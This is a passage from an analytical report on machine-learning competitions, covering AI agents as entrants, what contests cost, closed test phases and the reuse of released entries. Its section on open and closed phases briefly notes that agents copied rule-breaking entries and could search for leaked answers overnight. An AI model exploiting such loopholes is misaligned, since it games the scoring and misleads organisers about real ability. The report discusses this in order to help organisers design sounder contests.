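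Some conditions favoured the human entrants, who often had weeks or months to work and could see their public scores. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24 raised the share of MLE-bench competitions in which it won a medal from 8.7 to 11.8 percent. A failure in MLE-bench is therefore weak evidence that an agent would fail in a live contest, though a medal there is also weaker evidence of skill than one won live.

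Success on these 75 contests doesn't carry over to every field. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested AIDE and two other harnesses from the MLE-bench leaderboard, running GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models, on past medical-imaging contests. Most entries ranked in the lowest percentile against human experts, because the agents lacked specialist knowledge and made engineering mistakes. These contests had also finished, so the models may have remembered material from them, but any such memory helped little.

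### DrivenData's trials

DrivenData, a company that runs data-science contests, has tried AI agents on three of its own contests. Clark's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex the same prompt, the contest documents and 24 hours each. The staff told the agents to continue when they stopped but gave no advice on data science. The staff compared the results with existing leaderboards, two of them from practice contests, so these were not live entries either.

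In the table, "final" is the place of the entry the agent selected, and "best" is the place of its highest-scoring entry.

| Contest | Entrants | Claude, final | Claude, best | GPT, final | GPT, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in wildlife photographs | 573 | 51 | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| Who gets a flu vaccine | 2,277 | 251 | 251 | 297 | 297 |
| Children's reading exercises (audio) | 37 | 33 | 19 | 19 | 12 |

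The agents did well in the two practice contests and worse in the third, a recent contest with prize money. Claude's final entry there scored below the simple example program that DrivenData gives all entrants. Ranks alone can be misleading. In the vaccine contest, Claude placed 251st but achieved 93 percent of the winner's improvement over the example program, because the leading scores were close together.

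Clark attributes the gap between final and best places to overfitting to the training data. In the photograph contest, Claude planned to check its models on five different splits of the data but used only one. Clark suspects that the agents avoid long computations, since they rarely started training runs longer than 15 minutes. But the "best" places overstate what the agents could have achieved with better checks. GPT produced 62 entries in the audio contest, so the highest test score among them partly reflects luck. With nine days instead of one, GPT rose from 12th to 7th.

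### A first place in March 2026

In live contests, people have so far directed much of the AI agents' work. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* is a contestant's account of winning a Kaggle Playground contest in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen customer who left had received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen one who stayed.

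The three models wrote over 600,000 lines of code for 850 experiments. For each experiment, the program divided the training data into several parts and predicted the customers in each part using a model trained only on the other parts. These predictions gave each experiment a score and served as inputs for further models that learned how to combine them, a method called *stacking*. The winning entry stacked 150 of the 850 models in four levels.

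The contestant had the language models follow a plan that experienced Kaggle competitors use: study the data, build simple models, improve the inputs to those models, and then combine the models. The contestant also supplied some of the ideas and decided when to merge results. Many of the suggested prompts are requests for a complete replacement program, so many of the 600,000 lines of code were probably near-copies of earlier ones.

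The win shows that an expert with agents and fast hardware can beat the field, but not how much the agents contributed, because no one ran a comparison without them. Small gains may also have decided the ranking, since two of the crowded leaderboards in MLE-bench come from earlier Playground contests. NVIDIA also sells the processors that made so many experiments practical.

Andrey Lukyanenko divided the work similarly in a three-month contest on the geology of oil wells. *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal* reports that agents wrote essentially all the code while he chose what to try, and that he finished 93rd of more than 6,000 teams. People are more likely to write about contests that went well, but *Post-Qualification Contribution* describes six weeks of heavy agent use that left the team outside the top 30 in a 2026 contest on plugging in cables with a robot arm.

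### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes an eight-week contest in 2026 to build the best very small language model. Nearly all entrants used agents. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 processors. Entries were scored on how well the model predicted held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The score was in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of text with the model's help, so lower was better. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.22.

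More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries, at times hundreds in a day, and the vast majority mentioned using agents. Agents made entering easy, as did a million dollars' worth of computing from a sponsor. Many entries were small changes to the leading entries at the time. This spread good ideas quickly, but when an entry broke the rules and scored unusually well, other people's agents sometimes copied that idea too and developed it further.

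OpenAI gives more detail on valid entries that came close to breaking the rules. One kept training its model during the test. It predicted a passage, received its score, and only then trained on that passage, discarding the changes at the end of each document. If it had trained on each passage first, the score would have measured memory. Another entry needed sample text to decide how to round the model's parameters, and had the model generate that text.

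The staff couldn't read every entry and keep the leaderboard current, so they built a bot on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to flag suspicious entries for human review. The staff themselves judged and reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard. Some participants also used automated tools to check their work against the rules before submitting it.

Reproducing an entry confirms its score but doesn't reveal whether hundreds of successive small changes have fitted the leading entries to one sample of text. Participants had the dataset and the scoring program from the start, and OpenAI describes no later test on unseen text. Scoring the top entries on new FineWeb pages would have provided a closed phase with little extra work.

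### The growth in ARC Prize entries

ARC Prize received 15,154 entries in 2025, about as many as in 2024. In 2026, according to Faisal, it received 98,208, but it ran two Kaggle contests instead of one. The number of teams grew almost as fast.

| | 2025 (one contest) | 2026 (two contests) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 15,154 | 98,208 | 6.5 times |
| Teams | 1,455 | 8,466 | 5.8 times |
| Entries per team | 10.4 | 11.6 | 1.1 times |

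Agents may have enabled more people to take part. If they had mainly led each team to submit more often, entries per team should have risen much more. The rise in paper prize submissions from 90 to 708 is consistent with this, since language models also make writing a paper easier.

But agents are only one possible cause. The second contest, on games, was new and may have attracted people with no interest in the grid puzzles. The ARC-AGI-2 contest had 3,543 teams, 2.4 times as many as in 2025, so over half of the 2026 total came from the games. ARC Prize also added prizes in the middle of that contest, the first worth $37,500, and supplied a starter kit that let contestants edit one file and submit it with a single command. Asking teams whether they used agents, and comparing entries per team within the ARC-AGI-2 contest, would help separate these causes.

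### Effects on the open and closed phases

Agents make it easy to use every permitted upload, so more teams may come close to the largest gain that the upload limit allows on the public leaderboard. But most of the extra experiments that agents run need no uploads. At five uploads a day, the winner of the March contest could have tested only about 155 of 850 models on the leaderboard in a month. The larger risk may be overfitting to the training data, as happened in DrivenData's trials, and the closed phase exposes this kind of overfitting.

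Loopholes are a more serious problem because a private leaderboard doesn't remove them. A file that leaks the answers usually leaks them for both the public and private test cases. An agent can try hundreds of odd file properties overnight, and DrivenData's instruction to agents not to give up until they reached a stated score could encourage this. Organisers can have an agent run the same search before a contest opens. Such a search might well have found the pizza column.

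When many submissions are nearly the same, luck is less likely to raise the winning score much. But teams that ask the same few models for ideas are not making independent attempts, even if there are a thousand of them. If they all fail, the task may be hard, or the models may all have missed the same approach, so a low winning score is weaker evidence that the task is hard.

A place on a live leaderboard is now a weaker measure of how AI compares with people. In 2020, finishing in the top 10 percent meant beating 90 percent of the human teams, but in 2026 the competing teams consist of people and agents in unknown proportions. Organisers could restore the comparison by paying a group of experts to work on the new tasks without agents, but they would have to supervise the experts.

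### What organisers have changed

Kaggle does not seem to have a general rule on coding agents, so contest hosts set their own. ML Marathon's *Code of Conduct & Rules*, for a University of Wisconsin event on Kaggle, calls coding agents "allowed and expected", subject to conditions. Every team must also submit a written account of its work, and other teams comment on the draft. Upload limits remain common. Pokémon's *AIはポケカを超えられるか?*, the rules for a 2026 contest between programs that play the Pokémon card game, allows each team five uploads a day.

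Other rules restrict agents indirectly. The ARC Prize allows no internet access during scoring, so an agent that runs over a network can help write an entry but can't be part of it. Contests with confidential data often forbid sending the data to another company. According to Clark, this leaves contestants with agents that run on their own machines and are roughly a year behind the best.

Kaggle's Meg Risdal has proposed contests in which AI systems are the official entrants. *Agent 時代の Kaggle 展望* (Ishihara, 2026) quotes her calling for "competitions, but for models and agents", with benchmarks based on problems that companies now solve with AI instead of human talent.

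## What a competition costs

Prize money is the most visible cost of a competition but often a small one. Organisers usually spend more on preparing data, building the scoring software and checking entries, and the entrants' unpaid work may well be worth more than all of that combined. A closed phase with new tasks is expensive mainly because people have to write the tasks and get entrants' programs to run, while the computing can be cheap.

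### Prizes and platform fees

ML Contests, a website that tracks competitions, counted over 390 contests in 2025 with more than $16 million in prizes. The average was about $41,000 per contest, though a few large prizes probably raise it well above the typical amount. The site's 2023 count included only contests that offered more than $1,000 or belonged to a conference, and many contests offer less. Codabench, a free platform maintained at Université Paris-Saclay, reports that it and its predecessor CodaLab gained 619 public competitions in 2025, with $269,000 in prizes won, or about $430 per competition.

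Organisers can run a contest without paying a fee on six of the eight general platforms that Ustyuzhanin and Carlens compare, sometimes with restrictions. A free contest on Kaggle, for example, gets less publicity and a narrower choice of metrics. For a full Kaggle contest, The Learning Agency's *Best Practices for Data Science Competitions in Education* puts the fee at $50,000 with a standard metric and up to $60,000 with a custom one. Prizes typically add $50,000 to $150,000.

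Grand Challenge, a platform for medical imaging, charges at least 6,000 euros to host a competition, of which 1,000 pays for computing and storage. According to Grand Challenge's *December 2024 Cycle Report* (2024), first-time organisers find the computing bill hard to predict, so they can now pay for extra use afterwards and set a maximum, at which the competition closes automatically. An organiser who ignores the warnings at 70 and 90 percent could spend the whole budget on the open phase and leave nothing for the closed one.

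### Data, design and staff time

In the 2020 contest Learning to Run a Power Network, programs controlled a simulated electricity grid. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks, Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024) lists costs for the contest that add up to 390,000 euros. Scientific design cost 170,000 euros, engineering 120,000 and data 70,000. Prizes, travel and conference costs came to 30,000, or 8 percent of the total. The contest had about 300 participants, so the organisers spent roughly 1,300 euros per participant.

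Data can cost even more when people have to label them. The Learning Agency reports spending $550,000 on 26,000 school essays for a contest on judging arguments, or about $21 per essay. Human scoring cost $250,000, and the rest went to removing names and other personal details. Even with the highest Kaggle fee and the largest prize fund in the agency's range, the essays would make up 72 percent of the total cost.

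Richard and colleagues' estimates of the staff time for a contest add up to 960 hours, about six months of full-time work for one person. More than half of that comes before the contest opens, and running it takes only 100 hours. But the estimates leave out repairing entries and reproducing the winners' results, and grading can take far longer than they allow. First Proof's thirty reviewers, working eight hours a day for two days, would have spent 480 hours on a single batch of ten mathematics problems.

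### Repairing and checking entries

In a code competition, the organisers also have to get the entrants' programs to run. Saroufim and colleagues report that more than half of the build files submitted to the LLM Efficiency Challenge didn't work, mainly because teams had named a software library without specifying its version. The organisers' machines then fetched a newer version that was incompatible with the entry.

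Other entries took so long to compile custom code for the graphics card that the build timed out, or pointed to files that existed only on the entrant's own computer. Some entries also contained private access keys, which the organisers had to find and remove before releasing the entries.

A program that built successfully could still fail later. About 10 percent of submissions ran out of memory while answering questions, and about 30 percent ran out of time. The organisers put a lot of work into repairing entries. They also required finalists to submit their training code, and a member of the team reran it manually to confirm the results and check for cheating.

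Renting the machines for all this would have cost fairly little. The table gives rough upper bounds based on the contest's time limits. The number of entries in the closed test comes from the teams' accounts.

| Step | Entries | Maximum hours per entry | Maximum machine hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open test, 600 questions | 225 | 5 | 1,125 |
| Closed test, 5,000 questions | 47 | 10 | 470 |
| Rerunning the finalists' training | 20 | 24 | 480 |

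Saroufim and colleagues give rental prices of $1 an hour for an A100 and $0.35 for a 4090. At the higher price, these steps would cost at most about $2,100, not counting the practice runs on Discord or the final evaluation. Staff time probably cost much more. If repairing a broken entry took two hours and checking a finalist took a working day, the organisers spent nearly 400 hours on both, worth about $19,000 at $50 an hour.

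Much of this work is avoidable. Grand Challenge's *How can I limit my compute costs?* suggests a public debugging phase with a small test set, followed by a final test that allows perhaps one submission. Teams in the LLM Efficiency Challenge could do something similar through a Discord bot, but they didn't have to. If the organisers had accepted only entries that built automatically and answered a few sample questions, the teams would have had to fix most of these faults themselves.

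### Scoring with fewer questions

Before the LLM Efficiency Challenge closed, its organisers realised that they would get more entries than their hardware could handle, especially in the 4090 track. Getting enough machines at the right time was a bigger problem than money. If they had ten cards, testing the whole field on 600 questions would have taken less than five days. Asking ten times as many open questions at the same speed would have taken up to 50 hours per entry and 47 days for the whole field.

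They cut the number of questions with Sparse HELM, which keeps every scenario but uses fewer questions from each. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, where they resampled the published HELM results of 37 models to see which savings did the least harm. Running all of HELM on one model could cost over $10,000 or take over 4,000 GPU hours.

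Dropping whole scenarios made the rankings much less reliable, because models have different strengths, but dropping questions did little harm. With a tenth of the questions, the ranking was nearly the same, and even with one question in 400, models stayed in roughly the same small groups. Neighbouring models often swapped places even on the full test, but with a quarter of the questions, models two places apart swapped less than 5 percent of the time on average.

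Those results may be too optimistic for a contest. HELM's models differed widely in size and quality, whereas many of the contest entries were versions of the same few base models and had similar scores.

Saroufim and colleagues compared scores from the smaller tests with those from the larger final evaluation. The two agreed well on most parts of the test, but on a few they scattered more than the organisers had expected. The combined scores agreed better. Some of the scatter is probably sampling error. With 600 questions in six scenarios, each scenario has about 100, which gives a standard error of about five points for an entry that gets 60 percent right. On a part with only 20 questions, the standard error would be eleven points.

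When a short test decides who advances, it matters how many entries end up on the wrong side of the cut. If the top half advances, the true abilities follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and each score has a standard error e, the expected share is

arctan(e/s)/π

On 600 questions, e is about two points. If s is six points, about 10 percent of entries are misplaced, or six of the 57 in the 4090 track. Three of those would advance in place of three that deserved to. If s is only three points, about eleven entries are misplaced. The number falls if the entries tend to miss the same questions, since errors they share don't change their order. The calculation uses plain accuracy, so it is only a rough guide to a ranking by win rates.

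Most of the misplaced entries would be close to the cut. A stricter cut would have been a bigger risk in this contest, because Birbal, which ranked 20th in the open phase, would have missed a cut at 15. More questions from the same six scenarios might not have changed that.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend a gradual version. A model starts with 20 questions per scenario and moves on to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set only while it could still rank near the top. On seven new models, this cut computing by a factor of up to 200 and gave ranks close to those from the full set. But a contest using this method should not rank by win rates, because these depend on which other models are compared. In HELM, the top two models swapped places when the researchers removed a weaker third one. Eliminating weak entries could therefore change the leader without any new answers.

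Eliminating entries in stages can also make the final result more reliable. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens cite work showing that a trial round can reduce overfitting in the choice of winner. On a fresh test, the best score among 57 equally good and unrelated entries would be about 2.3 standard errors too high, compared with about 1.5 among ten.

### What entrants spend

According to Saroufim and colleagues, most finalists trained their models for 15 to 20 hours, which cost about $7 on a rented 4090 or $20 on an A100. Teams usually train several versions, so ten full runs would have cost $70 to $200. The contest's limit of one graphics card and one day kept these costs low. Amazon's cloud division and Lambda Labs also donated computing, and some entrants without a graphics card developed their models through the Discord bot, at the organisers' and sponsors' expense. Such support can exceed the prize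 money. AIcrowd lists a 2025 contest for game-playing agents with $20,000 in prizes and $45,000 in computing credits.

Labour is a much larger cost, and most of it is unpaid. The following estimate for a contest with 1,000 teams is only illustrative and uses guessed hours. The hours for the least active group are in line with Chan and colleagues' estimates for an experienced engineer.

| How seriously the team competes | Teams | Hours per team | Total hours |
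|---|---|---|---|
| Tries a few ideas | 600 | 10 | 6,000 |
| Works on it for several weeks | 300 | 60 | 18,000 |
| Competes for a top place | 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| **All teams** | **1,000** | | **54,000** |

The teams' combined labour is an estimated 54,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work, and would be worth $2.7 million at $50 an hour. The average prize fund of $41,000 would pay them 76 cents an hour. Even if the true number of hours were a third of this estimate, the labour would be worth $900,000. Coding agents may now reduce the hours each team needs, but they also add to its computing bill.

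Organisers therefore get far more work than they pay for, which is a large part of a competition's appeal. Some of that work is of no use to them, since hundreds of teams may try the same idea. The teams can benefit too. Richard and colleagues list learning, access to expensive data, publications and job offers among the reasons people enter. But a contest that costs its organisers little money can still take a lot of people's time to answer a question.

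### Little diagnosis and late results

A closed phase also limits what entrants can learn from a failure. In PUMA, a medical-imaging contest on Grand Challenge, entrants whose program crashes see only the message "Algorithm failed on one or more cases". PUMA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that the organisers hide the detailed logs because a program could print the secret labels into them. Entrants then have to guess whether their program ran out of memory or couldn't read an unusual image.

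Organisers can usually use a closed test only once. In CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023), a later contest on power networks, the platform tested each team's last working model once on private data. It then opened a "legacy phase" in which people could see whether they would have beaten the winners. This gives the contest's software some further use, but a new contest with prizes would need new test data.

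Results can also come too late. The organisers' analysis of the LLM Efficiency Challenge appeared in March 2025, about 17 months after the competition ended on 25 October 2023. By then, much better open models had replaced the ones the teams had fine-tuned. The finding that open scores barely predicted closed ones was still of interest, but the advice on choosing a base model was out of date.

The closed phase caused little of this delay. The organisers held their workshop with the winners at the conference in December 2023, and their paper cites web pages they looked up in late May and early June 2024, so they were probably already writing it then. In 2025, ARC Prize announced its winners 32 days after its final deadline. Organisers could publish a table of scores at that point and explain the results later.

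### When a closed phase is worth adding

An open phase needs more computing time with every upload. Suppose 1,000 teams may each upload a program five times a day for 90 days, they use a tenth of that allowance, and each run takes an hour. The organisers then need 45,000 machine hours for the open phase, but only 1,000 to score one final entry per team. In a prediction contest, where teams upload predictions instead of programs, the computing time is negligible in both cases.

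The cost of a closed phase depends mostly on where its tasks come from. If the organisers already have a large set of labelled examples, they can keep part of it for the final ranking at almost no cost, and nearly every contest should do this, though it makes the live scores noisier. Writing new tasks costs far more. If an expert charges $500 to write and check a problem, 100 problems cost $50,000, which is more than the average prize fund. A score on 100 problems has a standard error of up to five percentage points, and halving it would take 400 problems and $200,000.

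New kinds of tasks are worth paying for when the organisers want to know how a system handles unfamiliar work, because they can't learn that from more of the same questions. A company that only wants to score school essays would do better to spend the money on more essays.

The closed phase of the LLM Efficiency Challenge was cheap because the organisers took its tasks from existing benchmarks. It used at most 470 machine hours and changed the winner of the 4090 track, so it was worth running. Testing ten rejected entries in each track would have added at most $135 in machine rental.

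## What released entries and infrastructure are worth

A competition can stay useful after it ends, because others can study and improve the entries or test newer systems with the same scoring software. The clearest evidence comes from the ARC Prize contests, where entrants have run an earlier winner's model and measured how much their own changes added. In many other cases, organisers can show only that the material is available.

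### What each kind of release lets others check

| Released material | What others can find out with it |
|---|---|
| Winning code | Whether the result is reproducible, and whether the method works on other tasks |
| All entries, including failures | What the winners did that weaker teams did not |
| Model parameters | How the same trained model does on new questions |
| Scoring software | Whether the organisers scored correctly, and how a newer system would have done |
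| Submission records | How scores changed with feedback, and how well public scores predicted private ones |
| The test and its answers | Whether questions were faulty, and whether a training set contains them |

Submission records are easy to publish, and a good deal of research already uses them. Kaggle releases a database, Meta Kaggle, of its contests, teams and submissions, with their public and private scores. Roelofs and colleagues used it for their study of 120 contests, and Bönisch and Losaria used it for their history of the platform. An organiser can see the gap between public and private scores in one contest, but needs records from many contests to tell whether that gap is normal. The database does not contain the predictions, so researchers can't use it to check whether two entries made the same mistakes.

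### What the LLM Efficiency Challenge released

In their abstract, Saroufim and colleagues say they are releasing all competition entries, but the list in the body of their paper is narrower. It has links to the winners' code, the training set-up files of the teams that reached the second round, and every team's build instructions for the server that answered questions. It also includes the organisers' modified version of HELM and their evaluation scripts.

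The list does not mention the fine-tuned models' parameters or a table of each entry's scores. Build instructions usually download the parameters from wherever the team stored them, so an entry is lost if the team deletes that copy. The table would have been easy to provide and would have revealed no test questions. With both scores for every entry, outsiders could see whether the correlation of −0.08 in the 4090 track covers ten entries or thirty, which greatly affects what it means.

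The modified HELM is probably the most reusable part, since anyone can test a new model on the same questions. But the closed tasks came from public benchmarks, and a model released since 2023 may well have trained on them. A high score today would therefore not mean the same as a high score in the contest.

Saroufim and colleagues name one later work that the contest motivated, a 2024 study by Gromov and colleagues on *layer pruning*, which deletes whole layers of a language model to make it smaller, then fine-tunes what remains to repair the damage. Gromov and colleagues, whose study appeared a year before the organisers' paper, thank the challenge in their acknowledgements for getting them started on the project. The contest deserves some credit for prompting the research, but this is not evidence that anyone has reused the released entries.

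### Code that stops working and keys left in files

Many of the released build files were already broken when the teams submitted them. The organisers traced the most common failures to changes in PEFT and Transformers, the two libraries entrants used most. A build file that doesn't specify a library's version may install a different version today than it did at submission.

An entry that builds can still behave differently from the original. Most teams developed their training code without Docker, the packaging software the contest required, and converted it afterwards. According to Saroufim and colleagues, some of these conversions introduced subtle numerical errors. Somebody who reruns such an entry and gets a lower score can't easily tell whether the original result was wrong or the software has changed. Organisers can avoid most of this by saving the package they scored, including its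 libraries and parameters, instead of only the instructions for building it. That takes far more storage, and they have to check that every licence allows them to share the contents.

They also have to search the package for secrets, such as the Hugging Face access keys that turned up in the LLM challenge. Removing a key from the public copy doesn't disable it. The organisers and anyone else with the original files could still use it, so the team also has to cancel it.

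### From one ARC winner to the next

Entrants in the ARC contests have borrowed from earlier winners since the first contest. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's description of its newest benchmark, says that the winner of the 2020 Kaggle contest solved about 20 percent of the private tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations on grids. Most solvers used this approach for the next three years. NVARC, the 2025 winner, started from the ARChitects' 2024 program, which trained its model further on each new puzzle.

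NVARC's release makes it possible to measure what the next entrants gained from it. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) report 189 runs on the 120 hidden tasks behind the 2026 contest's live leaderboard. They started with NVARC's released model and also tried two newer open Qwen models.

| System | Live score |
|---|---|
| NVARC's released model, unchanged | 28.96% (average) |
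| The same model, fine-tuned on 1,920 real ARC tasks | 31.72% (average) |
| The fine-tuned model, with better use of the four graphics cards | 33.06% (average of five runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with their training and answering procedure | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reduced in size to fit the hardware | 56.67% |

Repeated runs of the same NVARC set-up had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.87 points. Even if the first figure in the table averages only two runs, the total gain of 4.1 points is about 2.5 standard errors of the difference, so lucky runs are unlikely to explain it. Some of the gain may still come from choosing whatever suited these particular 120 tasks, because Nguyen and Trinh made many runs on them and did not yet have private scores.

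A winning entry can quickly lose its value as a starting point. The two Qwen models are general reasoning systems that other people developed for other purposes, yet after some adaptation they did much better than NVARC's model, which can do little except output grids. The first Qwen model began at 26.81 percent, and most of its improvement came from how Nguyen and Trinh ran it, not from the extra training. For instance, they limited how long it could reason about each puzzle and had it write a short program that they could check against the puzzle's examples.

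When it announced its 2025 results, ARC Prize expected the newly released approaches to push AI reasoning further in 2026. This was partly right. Entrants improved on NVARC's model by a few points, but newer base models made a much larger difference to Nguyen and Trinh's scores.

The released model also helps check whether the test became easier. NVARC's live score was 27.64 percent in 2025, and a slightly updated version of its model averaged 28.96 percent on the 2026 leaderboard. If the new contest had been much easier, the old model should have gained far more. The rise in the winning score from 24 to 91 percent must therefore come almost entirely from better entries.

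Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, also reused NVARC's solution, combining it with a program of their own. Their program contains no neural network and processes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on the contest's hardware, which leaves nearly the whole time limit for NVARC's. The combination scored 31.53 percent on the live leaderboard, and Case and Danger conclude that it is better than either part alone. But if their copy of NVARC performs like the one that Nguyen and Trinh tested, it would reach 31.53 percent by itself about one time in ten. Several runs with and without the added program would show whether it improves the score.

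### What the 2026 winners built on

Faisal reports that all the winning solutions of 2026 are open source but doesn't say what their developers started from. The results of a mid-contest prize in June partly show this for ARC-AGI-3, the contest with games. The June winner was The Duck by Tufa Labs, which ARC Prize describes as a "spiritual successor" to Stochastic Goose, the program that had won an earlier preview contest. The Duck uses an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, which plays by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs later won the final.

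The second- and third-placed teams in June both started from a template that ARC Prize supplied and replaced its language model with Google's Gemma-4-31B. The organisers' template was more directly useful to these two teams than any earlier winner's code.

Publishing the June entries also let others see which parts mattered. The second-placed program has a switch for each of its features, so anyone can turn one off and measure the effect. The third-placed team built software to generate several possible moves and choose between them, but its best run used none of it. Tufa Labs likewise found that hand-made tools made its model play worse. A short description of the winning methods might have listed these features as strengths.

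Reuse is probably more common than acknowledgements suggest. ARC Prize requires entrants to put their own code under a licence such as CC0 or MIT-0, neither of which obliges later users to name the source. Some name it anyway; for example, *Kepler* (2026), a system for playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, credits two other projects, Retrodict and Tycho, for mechanisms it adopted.

### Research papers and failed entries

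The ARC Prize also rewards papers, and the top paper of 2025 has had many successors. It introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which improves its answer to a puzzle over several rounds. With only 7 million parameters, TRM solved 45 percent of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent in ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites at least seven other papers on recursive models from 2026 alone. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) compares TRM with VARC, a method that treats the puzzles as images and received an honourable mention in 2025. VARC normally also learns from hundreds of thousands of computer-generated examples, but the comparison leaves these out so that both methods train only on ARC's own tasks.

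This is real scientific influence, but it's hard to say how much of it is due to the prize. TRM simplified an earlier model, and other researchers could have followed it up without a contest, though the prize may have drawn attention to it.

Teams write less often about failed entries, though these accounts can save other teams a lot of time. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes three months of work by two people that ended with a live score of 1.67 percent, the equivalent of two tasks out of 120. They had extended SOAR, the runner-up for the 2025 paper prize, which trains a language model on its own attempts to write programs. They separate the reasons for the poor result that they understand from those they don't, and they released their training scripts and datasets.

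Nguyen and Trinh also published a negative result. They generated 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 rules, which took more than three days of computing to build and check. No NVARC model that they trained on artificial puzzles beat the one trained only on real tasks. Since NVARC had relied heavily on artificial puzzles, another team could easily have spent weeks on the same idea.

Most contests do not require entrants or organisers to write such reports. NeurIPS (2025) let the organisers of its 18 competitions submit their analyses to either the following year's datasets and benchmarks track or a separate volume of competition papers.

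### Lessons from the Nemotron contest

In 2026, NVIDIA ran a Kaggle contest in which every team fine-tuned the same open model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, to solve reasoning puzzles. Teams submitted only a small set of added parameters, using the LoRA technique, and all entries ran on the same type of machine. More than 5,000 people in 4,000 teams took part. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* draws five lessons from their entries and forum posts:

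- Check every step of the worked solutions used for training, since a solution can reach the right answer by invalid reasoning.
- Keep the model's reasoning short enough to fit the permitted length.
- Let the model memorise patterns that recur, so that it only has to work out what is new in each puzzle.
- Use other software to prepare training examples, because entries could not run it during the test.
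- Measure each type of puzzle separately, since an average can hide a loss in one type behind a gain in another.

Reuse of the second lesson is well documented. Tong Hui Kang won a prize during the contest for openly shared work on puzzles about strings of ones and zeros. His method avoided long searches through every possible rule, and the teams that finished first, second and third all extended it. One improvement was to write the strings in hexadecimal, where each character stands for four binary digits, so 10110010 becomes B2. This leaves the model more room to reason because it has less to write out.

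Sharing during a contest helps everybody improve, but then the teams' results are no longer independent. If Kang's method had contained a mistake, the top three might all have inherited it.

NVIDIA's other lessons rest mostly on what successful teams said they did, so it is unclear whether unsuccessful teams did the same. If 90 percent of both the top and bottom teams checked their worked solutions, checking would not explain why the top teams did better. The contest would be well suited to finding out, because all entries use the same model and hardware. Researchers could take a random sample of entries from the whole ranking and compare how the teams prepared their data.

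It is also unclear how far the lessons apply outside the contest. NVIDIA sensibly recommends measuring by type for customer support and code repair, but the contest didn't test this. The winning team's model memorised a catalogue of patterns for one family of number puzzles. A company whose problems don't fall into neat families may gain little from doing the same.

NVIDIA has also reused contest work in its own products. In its account of winning the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad contest, the company says it added the team's improvements to its public NeMo-Skills software and used key data and techniques to train a commercial-scale model, Llama Nemotron Ultra. But one of the winners said the team would have worked on mathematical reasoning even without the contest, so for NVIDIA the contest mainly added an outside test of whether the work had succeeded.

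### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge produced immediately useful results as well as code for later use. In the final, whose results came out in August 2025, seven teams' programs searched widely used open-source software for security flaws planted by the organisers and tried to repair them. DARPA reported that the programs found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. Those discoveries were valuable to the software's users even if nobody ran the programs again.

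DARPA released four of the seven systems straight away and said that the others would follow. A software project that wants to use one would have to adapt it, because the teams wrote their systems for the contest's cloud computers. The project would also have to pay for every request the system makes to a language model. The $152 is therefore only a rough guide to what a project would pay, and it doesn't include the work of adapting the system.

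### Shared platforms

The most reused product of past competitions is probably the software for running them. Codabench hosted 519 new public competitions in 2025 and gained 31,608 users. Daily submissions rose from about 500 in January to more than 1,000 in December. SemEval, a yearly series of contests on language processing, ran more than twelve tasks there and accounted for over 20,000 submissions.

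An organiser who uses such a platform gets user accounts, an upload queue, a leaderboard and separate phases without programming them. In the power-grid contest that Richard and colleagues costed, engineering took 120,000 euros. A shared platform can't save all of that, because somebody still has to build whatever is specific to the task, such as a simulated power grid. Codabench's figures show that many people find the platform useful, but not how many hours it saves them. Surveying organisers about how long set-up took, with and without a platform, would give a better idea.

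Platforms also affect how long a contest stays usable. CodaLab, Codabench's predecessor, shut down at the end of 2025 after 13 years. Its *bundles*, which contain a contest's definition, data and scoring program, also work on Codabench, so organisers can move an old contest without rebuilding it. At least one contest from 2025, on breast cancer scans, has become a permanent benchmark on Codabench.

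### Releasing the test

Publishing a test lets outsiders find faulty questions, but organisers can no longer use it as a hidden test. Published solutions cause a similar problem more slowly, because companies collect training data from the web pages where they appear. MLE-bench therefore checked whether its agents were repeating old winning solutions. ARC Prize avoids part of the problem by publishing the winning code but not the hidden tasks, so a later model may have learned a winner's method but will not have seen the answers.

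Published tasks are useful for cleaning training data, too. Nguyen and Trinh compared their artificial puzzles with 19,721 existing ones, taken from ARC Prize's published files and three earlier artificial sets. They found no matches, even counting rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies as the same puzzle. Nobody outside ARC Prize can run this check on the hidden tasks, so an artificial puzzle that resembles one of them by coincidence would go unnoticed.

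### Is an open-source condition worth it?

ARC Prize requires teams to publish before they get an official score. This can keep one of the best entries out of the final ranking, as probably happened with Giotto.ai in 2025. Under a rule added in 2026, ARC Prize will remove teams in line for a prize if they refuse to publish.

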